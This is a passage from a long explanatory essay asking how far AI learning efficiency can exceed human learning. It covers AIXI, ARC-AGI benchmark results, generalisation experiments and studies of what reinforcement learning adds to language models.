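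Legg and Hutter use the same ideas to measure the intelligence of any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which can be any way of choosing actions on the basis of what has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards |
| *E* | All environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
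| *V*(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| *K*(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−*K*(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

In one environment, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. An agent that counts the results and adjusts its guesses will also do well in environments with biased coins, so it will usually have a higher total score across environments. Simpler environments count for more in that total. The same reward counts 1,024 times as much in a game that takes 20 bits to describe as in one that takes 30.

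An agent scores higher on this measure if it does well in a wide range of environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is only one environment and a fairly complex one. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude agent that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. AIXI has the highest possible score.

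### What "optimal" means here

AIXI is optimal on average, but another agent can do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. After twelve rounds, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say no and survive, but saying no would still not be the more intelligent choice.

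The no-free-lunch theorem does not contradict AIXI's optimality. No learner could beat the others in the tiny number game because every set had equal weight. The Legg–Hutter measure gives simple environments more weight, so an agent that expects simplicity does better on average. The optimality result is therefore only as convincing as the reasons for choosing those weights.

The weights depend on the choice of reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Any program can run in another language if it comes with an interpreter, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to the complexity of anything. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter after a million observations, but they can matter more than anything else after four examples. Suppose one language has a one-word command for the powers of two, and another has a one-word command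 for a set containing only 2, 8, 16 and 64. Learners that use these languages may generalise very differently from those four numbers, even though Solomonoff's theorem holds for both.

In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it nearly the maximum score. Other reference machines make AIXI itself behave absurdly. For example, AIXI may start by assigning such a high probability to losing all its rewards if it leaves a fixed routine that it never tries anything else. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Choosing a simple machine may avoid the absurd cases, but there is no agreed way to decide which machine is simplest.

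The average also covers many worlds unlike ours. If the shortest program for a world like ours takes a million bits, that world's weight in the average is 2 to the power of minus a million. An agent could therefore be helpless in our world with almost no effect on its score. Genewein and colleagues point out that restricting the measure to relevant worlds would require strong assumptions about which worlds those are. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources people care about and training a learner on it, which is roughly what AI developers already do.

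AIXI also has a problem with self-reference. It models only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. It therefore can't represent itself as part of the world, or represent another agent like itself. Genewein and colleagues say that a 2025 extension of the theory deals with both cases.

AIXI starts with no experience, so Genewein and colleagues think it should be compared with the procedure for training a language model rather than with a trained model. Comparing AIXI with people raises the same problem, because even a child has inherited assumptions that suit human life, and might learn to play with a new toy sooner than AIXI would.

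### Chollet's claim that people are near the optimum

Chollet's 2019 paper also defines intelligence by learning rather than skill. A system is more intelligent if it learns skills more efficiently over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how much the tasks require it to generalise. By this definition, a program that plays chess brilliantly after millions of games may be less intelligent than a person who plays decently after fifty games.

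In March 2026 Chollet wrote on X, "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." The economist Noah Smith quotes the posts on his blog, Noahpinion. Chollet compared becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder, rather than building a taller tower, because at some point the ball is so round that further improvement hardly matters. He accepted that even smart individuals are not quite at the bound. He also said machines would have other advantages, mostly greater speed and better memory, but thought people could get most of these from external tools.

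Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when talking about mathematics but would sound like any fairly smart person when recommending a place for lunch. Perhaps nobody could do much better at choosing lunch. Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that irreducible error is high in many fields and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting elections.

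Chollet has long opposed the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that the case he made against it in an earlier essay fails, but does not try to show that AI will improve itself this way. Similarly, showing that people are far from the best possible learner would not show that anyone can build a much better one.

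### Close to the best use of the evidence

Some evidence supports Chollet. In the number game, an ideal learner that initially considers "powers of two" and "even numbers" equally likely needs three examples to be 99% sure of powers of two, and people are almost certain after four. In Drugowitsch and colleagues' card game, a player free of random error would still need about 70% as many cards as people do to gather the same information.

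The comparison depends on what the ideal learner believes at the start. If it gives powers of two a one-in-a-million chance against even numbers, it needs ten examples to be 99% sure of powers of two, while a learner that already knows the answer needs none. The ratio therefore has no useful maximum unless the starting assumptions are specified. Chollet's 2019 definition takes account of them, but a system can then have a nearly perfect ratio even if its assumptions are poor. By starting with better assumptions, a designed system could learn from fewer examples than people do without using each example much better.

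Chollet says in AI Podcast Clips' *What is Intelligence?* that all intelligence is specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised in human experience. For example, people are born with some knowledge of goals and of other agents. Griffiths argued that limits on what one person can experience help explain why people need these inborn biases. Biases that help a child understand its parents are not obviously the best ones for studying proteins or subatomic particles.

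People can also be poor at collecting evidence, as Wason's experiment with triples of numbers showed. Experiments like the card game don't reveal this weakness, because the experimenter supplies the evidence.

Comparing people with current AI shows little about how close people are to the best possible learner. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. This makes people look very efficient beside language models, but both could be far from the optimum. The count also leaves out what people see and touch, and the long evolution that shaped the brain's built-in assumptions.

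Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that it was hard to know how well people would do on their measure without experiments. A newer test by Hector Zenil of King's College London and colleagues compares systems with an ideal one that can predict anything that isn't random. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that some newer language models did worse on it than older ones. Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless performance on such tasks and says that people cannot reach it, but they could still come very close.

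### Problems with many interacting parts

Most of the evidence that people learn efficiently comes from tasks with few variables. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell accepts that people are close to optimal on such tasks but argues that they do much worse when hundreds of variables interact, because even with a notebook they can think about only a few at once.

People are at a disadvantage mainly when a pattern both involves many variables and has no simple step-by-step description. For example, a light might be on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are up. Studying a few switches at a time would reveal no pattern, because the light still depends on the last switch even when the other 499 positions are known. But a person who thought of counting the switches that are up could find the rule and apply it with almost no working memory.

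Towell's example of such a pattern is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another as it takes shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately, which researchers had failed to do for decades. This is good evidence that a designed system can find patterns that unaided people cannot, but weaker evidence about sample efficiency, because AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 known structures. Chollet could reply that people can use AlphaFold as a tool, but AlphaFold finds the pattern for them, which a notebook doesn't do.

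Towell also uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that if people are good at the problems evolution prepared them for, they must be bad at others. The theorem guarantees that such problems exist, but they could all be random problems that no learner can solve. AlphaFold is stronger evidence because it shows that people did poorly on a problem with a real pattern.

Smith proposes that many such patterns remain to be found. He calls them "cloud laws", regularities that a machine could use but that are too complex for a person to grasp or explain. His main example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules of human communication with little success, and then language models learned to communicate without such rules. He suggests that economies or turbulent air might work the same way. This is speculative, and much less data exists about economies than about language. But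 if he is right, adding more people and notebooks would not be enough, because each person would still have to understand part of the pattern and explain it to the others.

### Estimates of the room above people

A few researchers have tried to estimate how much more efficient learning could become. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, model what might happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI software. The result depends partly on how far software can improve before reaching a limit. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Davidson explains that their estimate of this limit came from interviews in which people suggested ways to surpass the brain's efficiency and guessed how much each would add. He calls these estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should have been much wider.

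Davidson and Houlden also cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold gain might mean in practice. It could allow a thousand times as many copies of an AI that does research, each thinking four times as fast. Each copy would also be more capable, exceeding the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert exceeds a median one. Davidson and Houlden say they have little faith in the specific numbers.

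If these guesses are roughly right, systems could exceed people by much more than Chollet's ball suggests. But the guesses are about the computing needed for a given level of ability, whereas his ratio is about experience. A new training method could use a million times less computing and still need just as many examples.

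## How well current systems generalise

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel that AI models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He said a classmate who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career, because their ability carries over to other work.

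If Sutskever is right, models should need far more experience than people do and should struggle with problems unlike those they trained on.

### Puzzles with a few examples

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle collections that Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid is 3 by 3 and the second is 9 by 9, made up of nine blocks, one for each cell of the first. A coloured cell's block is a copy of the whole small grid, and a black cell's block is empty.

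In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI series, reports that people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from version 1 and 300 seconds on one from version 2, which often combines several rules. The foundation tested version 2 on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that at least some people could solve each puzzle. The average participant got about 60% right.

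In 2020 the best program solved about 20% of the private puzzles in version 1 of the ARC-AGI benchmark by trying combinations of hand-written operations. The best competition entry of 2024 reached 53.5%, using a neural network that trained briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. Language models that don't write out their reasoning still do poorly on version 1, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76% in December 2024.

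Version 2 remained difficult for about another year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning competition entry scored 24%, and the best commercial model at the end of 2025 scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*). In the competition results of 4 December, four teams passed 85% on version 2 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, using a system that runs offline.

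These scores are far above the average person's, but they probably overstate how well the systems generalise. The puzzle format is public, so a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on them. The foundation found signs of such training in Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. When the foundation gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours, the model's written reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does. The model could not have memorised the private puzzles, but solving a new puzzle after training on many similar ones is what Chollet calls local generalisation. The people in the comparison had no such practice.

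Some systems have solved puzzles with very little training data. ARC Prize describes CompressARC, which trains from scratch on only the puzzle it is solving. It solved between 20% and 34% of version 1 of the ARC-AGI benchmark, but only 4% of version 2. Case and Danger combined their solver, which has no neural network, with the winning network of 2025. The combination scored 31.53%, compared with 24% for the network alone, so the two methods seem to solve partly different puzzles.

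### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people:

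level score = (*h*/*a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the system takes and *h* is the human baseline. A system that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns slightly more than full marks on a level. Later levels count for more, so a system that completes only the first three of five levels can score at most 40% for the game.

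Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The "100%" for humans is therefore the score of someone who matches this baseline on every level. The average player's score must be lower, because the baseline excludes everyone who got stuck.

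| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

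The early failures on ARC-AGI-3 looked like failures to generalise. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 recorded attempts, describes one common pattern as "True Local Effect, False World Model". A model would correctly notice what an action did but misunderstand the game as a whole.

Part of the problem was memory. In the standard set-up, software discards a model's hidden reasoning after every move, and the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its reply. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly tripled, to 38.3%, once it could keep its reasoning and summarise old material when it ran out of room. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings as fair if all of a company's customers can use them and nobody developed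 them for the test.

Both columns of the table use the same networks, so differences in training cannot explain the gap between the columns. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The human players kept their memories throughout, so the right-hand column is the closer comparison with people. ARC Prize still thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to manage with its own notes.

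ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that when GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning between moves, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. But only actions count towards the score, and a model can consider any number of possible moves before it makes one. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. Astra therefore needed less experience of each game than people did, but it probably did at least as much reasoning.

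The models may have had much of this ability before their scores reflected it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked the program against everything that had happened so far, and used it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this method scored 99% on the public games in July. Without it, Opus 4.8 had scored only 1.5% on private games. Such a large difference is unlikely to be explained by the public games being easier and available for developers to study. Astra did something similar without outside help, inventing a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game.

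Added software can also obscure whether the model or the software's developers are doing the generalising. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general-purpose software around a model, showing them only three public games. When it tried one such program with Opus 4.6 on other games, the score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The researchers' ideas suited only the first of these, and the model did not compensate for that on the second.

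The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so the latest results are much better evidence of generalisation than those on version 2. But nobody outside the AI companies knows how many similar games the models practised on. Every game also has fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most situations people face.

### How much language a learner needs

A child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year. By thirteen, that adds up to fewer than 100 million, a tiny fraction of what a leading model trains on. But children and models learn different things, and a model might need most of its data to learn facts that no child knows.

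Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words, including a lot of speech and simple text. In the first year, the best network, ELC-BERT, chose the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" about 85% of the time. Individual people agree with the expected answer about 89% of the time. A model can therefore learn most of English grammar from roughly as many words as a child hears. But ELC-BERT went over its text hundreds of times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organisers have since limited entrants to ten passes. In 2024 they added questions about basic facts of the physical and social world, and the entries did little better than chance on them.

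One objection to such comparisons is that evolution did part of a child's learning. This must be true to some extent, but the genome is too small to hold anything like a model's training data. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes, some 80,000 times as much. Evolution could still have supplied a good inductive bias, which takes little space and can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Sutskever thinks this may explain why people learn to see and move so efficiently. He finds it less convincing for language, mathematics and programming, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them in detail, and suspects that people have a better learning method. His argument is stronger for programming than for language, because people have been talking for long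 enough that their brains may have adapted to it.

Children also learn from what they see, which word counts don't include. But sight can't explain the whole difference, since children born blind learn to speak well.

The other objection is that training is the wrong thing to measure. A trained model can learn from examples in its prompt without further training, so it may be fairer to compare its training with evolution and childhood together, and its use of a prompt with an adult's learning. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues found that nearly all the book's benefit to models on this task came from its example sentences rather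 than its explanations of grammar.

ARC-AGI-3 also measures this kind of learning, and Astra's efficiency there supports the objection. But what a model learns from a prompt is normally lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it, whereas people keep what they learn and build on it for years.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Anyone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can jump twice, even if they have never heard the two words together. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could do this by training them to turn commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" became WALK WALK. The training data combined words such as "walk" and "run" with many other words, but "jump" appeared only by itself. On new commands that used "jump" with other words, the best network was right about 1% of the time. When Lake and Baroni instead held back a random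 selection of commands for testing, so that each word had appeared in many combinations during training, accuracy was 99.8%. The networks could reliably use a word in new commands only if they had already seen it in many others.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small invented languages in which the same words kept changing their meanings. In one, "dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for doing something three times. Memorising meanings was useless, so the network had to learn to work them out from a few examples and recombine them. On a new language, it gave the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 81% for people who studied the same 14 examples and 58% for GPT-4. But it failed completely on commands that required longer sequences of actions than those in its training. The training had given it an inductive bias towards recombining words, but had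 not taught it to extend a pattern to greater lengths.

In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already overcome the problem of length with a larger language model. They showed one of OpenAI's models 14 examples of how to break commands into parts and solve the parts in turn, and it got 99.7% of the longer commands from the 2018 test right. It got only 16% right when the examples used ordinary written steps without that breakdown. The 2018 test had been public for years, so the model might have seen it in training, but this cannot explain why the same model did so much better with a different method.

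The second version of ARC-AGI is a harder test of the same ability, because many of its puzzles require the solver to discover several rules and combine them. The best systems now solve more than 90% of the puzzles. Practice on similar puzzles probably helped them, as the colours in Gemini's reasoning suggest. Still, neural networks can now recombine what they know.

### Altered versions of familiar problems

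A model that understands a problem should still solve it when the names and numbers change. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper from Apple, turned 100 primary-school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Several smaller models scored a few percentage points lower on the new versions, while GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

A model may score lower on altered problems for reasons other than poor generalisation. The new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, or the model may be making random errors, which repeated attempts would reveal. The original test may also have been in the training data, a problem known as contamination. In that case, the original score was too high and did not measure generalisation.

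Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) checked for contamination by having people write about 1,200 new problems that matched the style and difficulty of the well-known set Apple's researchers had used. Some families of models did several points worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about as well on both sets.

Apple's researchers got a much larger effect by adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Scores fell by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview and by about 65 for the worst model. Slips and contamination don't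 explain this well, because the arithmetic was no harder and the models could solve the same problems without the extra clause. The models seem to have learned that they should use every number in a school problem.

Schoolchildren make a similar mistake, although the researchers did not test people. In a French study from 1979, teachers told young pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. More than three-quarters of 97 children calculated an age from the numbers of animals, using the same shortcut, which school exercises had taught them.

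All of these models are now out of date. The closest current test is Humanity's First Exam, whose questions come in close variants. Most wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception, so the results give little evidence that new names, new numbers or an irrelevant clause still mislead current models.

### Shortcuts and fragmented knowledge

Training changes a network to make its answers more accurate on the training data. If an easy clue works as well there as the real rule, the network may learn the clue instead. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network chose it 22% of the time. In its training photographs, things with elephant skin had always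 been elephants, so it could identify them without learning their shape. By 2023 a much larger network from Google chose the shape 87% of the time, so reliance on shortcuts is not a fixed property of neural networks.

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a small network, of the same type as a language model, to predict the planets' next positions. It was almost perfect, even on solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then gave it some examples of the gravitational force on each planet and trained it to predict the rest. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them.

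The network predicted forces poorly after seeing a few examples, which should have been enough if it had predicted orbits by something like Newton's law. Software that searched for a formula to describe its predictions found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When the same procedure started from the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

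The test was partly unfair. The force depends on the planets' masses, which the network had little chance to learn because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network could work out from the positions it received.

Vafa and colleagues got a similar result with the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that keeps track of the board should treat them alike in any new task that depends only on the board. After training on 20 million games, a network of the type used in language models gave matching answers for matching boards 70% of the time, compared with 71% for an untrained network of the same design. Yet the trained network nearly always suggested legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings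 were often wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, because the networks had learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a related fault inside networks by comparing pairs of small networks that drew the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair had evolved over many generations as people chose images they found interesting, and the other was trained in the ordinary way to copy the finished picture. In the evolved network, changing a single number could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways, because no part of it represented the mouth as such. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models also store knowledge in this fragmented way, which would make it harder to reuse in new situations.

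These experiments used small networks that had learned a single task. A large language model learns many tasks at once, and a rule that helps with all of them is more useful than a separate shortcut for each, so the problem may shrink with scale. Written reasoning may also help, because a reasoner can find a compact rule by proposing laws and testing them, even if its intuitions are a collection of shortcuts. Scientists got from orbits to gravity this way rather than by predicting more orbits, and the models of Zeng and colleagues did the same when they wrote out the rules of a game as a program.

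### Sutskever's claim a year later

The strongest evidence against Sutskever's view comes from ARC-AGI-3. The best models scored 0.5% on it four months after his interview, and nine months after that, one of them got a perfect score with its reasoning retained. There is also some evidence from other fields. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better at controlling robots than earlier models, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. It scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for the previous version, and beat most systems built specifically for robots. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this, but the model worked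 out how the keyboard functioned from the code of two apps and wrote six games for it at the first attempt.

Mollick also finds that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, and that these weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. *ARC-AGI-3* offers a reason to expect such gaps. Reasoning models do best in fields that their training data covers thoroughly and where a program can check the answers, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. This overstates the contrast, since people also reason better about subjects they know, but it fits Sutskever's comparison of models to a student who has practised everything on the syllabus. The explanation fits the December results less well than the March ones, because nobody gave the models the rules of the private games.

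Sutskever's claim therefore looks wrong, or at least out of date, about learning a short, well-defined task from a few examples in a single session. It still looks right about training. Models take in at least 50,000 times as much language as people do before they can learn this quickly, and the ARC-AGI results don't reduce that figure. This inefficiency doesn't affect users when a task resembles something in the training data, because the developer has already trained the model on it. It matters when a job takes months to learn and nobody has written down how to do it.

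## Whether human data and human judgement cap what can be learned

A language model has nothing to imitate when nobody has written down how to do a job, which includes every job that people cannot yet do. Training on text makes a model better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If people then grade its answers, they can't reliably reward a better answer when they can't tell that it is better. A system trained this way might approach the best human reasoning without going much beyond it.

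Imitation alone can make a learner a little better than the people it imitates. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest make a variety of mistakes, none of them common. A network that learns these frequencies and always plays the most common move will find the best one every time. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on games by players rated 1,000 or less. It played at about 1,500, enough to score roughly 95% against a player rated 1,000. But this removes only the errors that differ from player to player, so the network still learns any mistake that most players make.

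Human text also records things that its writers could not explain. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, gives a hypothetical example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* A model that has read everything written up to 1601 must predict the positions of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe wrote in his journal. Brahe never discovered how planets move, but a model that did would predict his entries better, so training would favour it. This is a good argument that learning from human records does not, in principle, limit a model to what humans understood, but training might not find the law behind the data. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated solar systems predicted orbits almost perfectly without learning Newton's law of gravity.

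### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The board game Go provides the clearest case of a system that did better without human data. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions in games people had played online, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and at first played at random.

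AlphaGo Zero's network in effect learns from a slightly stronger player, which is the same network aided by search. Given a position, the network assigns each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search program uses these outputs to explore promising continuations, and it usually picks a better move than the network would alone. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The next search then starts from better probabilities and estimates, and finds better moves.

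Science News' *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input* reports that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million practice games in three days and rediscovered many strategies that people had developed over thousands of years. It then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that the earlier version had needed 30 million practice games over several months. ZME Science reports that after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, a much stronger version that had started from human games, by 89 to 11.

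These matches do not isolate the effect of human data, because the versions differed in other ways. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but within a day of self-play AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player. Search also raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from 3,055 to 5,185. By the rating formula, a player that far behind would win, on average, fewer than one game in 100,000.

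Go has several advantages that most fields lack. The rules are complete, so a computer can simulate as many games as it has time for. They also determine the winner, so nobody has to judge the play. A system that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so it always has something to learn. Drug development has none of these advantages, because no program can simulate a human body accurately and a trial may take years. Mathematics and programming come closer, since a proof assistant or a set of tests can supply the reward, but somebody still has to find problems of the right difficulty.

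### Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning

Reinforcement learning is training that makes successful actions more likely. In a common method for language models, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt fails, they all score the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Some researchers therefore suspect that the method only makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

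Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving a problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Suppose a model has a 1% chance on each of two problems. Its average score is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 256. If training raises its chance on the first problem to 90% and cuts its chance on the second to zero, its average rises to 45% with one attempt but falls to 50% with 256, because it can now solve only the first problem.

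Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models solved more problems on one attempt, but their base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one benchmark, a base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could produce this result in mathematics, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound.

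*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this. On other mathematics benchmarks, the researchers found that base models often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that the trained model did better than the base model when they counted only sound solutions. They used another language model to judge soundness, so the result depends on how accurate its judgements were.

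A cleaner test uses problems that the base model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it in training. A small model failed every puzzle of one type in 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, after which the model occasionally solved a whole puzzle. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 training steps, then rapidly improved until it solved the whole set. It had learned something the base model could not do in any practical number of attempts. Models trained this way still did badly on problems that required a different kind of idea from those in training.

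The two sides may have been studying different kinds of problem. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems that the models could solve within 128 attempts. But training them on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally, increased the share they could solve of both those problems and ones with up to 20 operations. The earlier study by Yue and colleagues mostly used standard benchmarks, and base models have already seen a lot of similar material.

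Studies from 2026 find that reinforcement learning usually adds little to the range of problems a model can solve, and they help to explain why. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from. On physics problems, the average gain was 4.6 percentage points. Finishing within the length limit accounted for 1.7 points, getting more of the finished answers right for 2.6, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts for only 0.3. All 20 had started from models that could already reason at length, which left less to add. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve in 32 attempts if it began straight after training on text, before the model had studied worked solutions to the same questions.

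Training for too long can also hide gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that some problems a model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number became unsolvable. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the model's score with one attempt per problem rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but its score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

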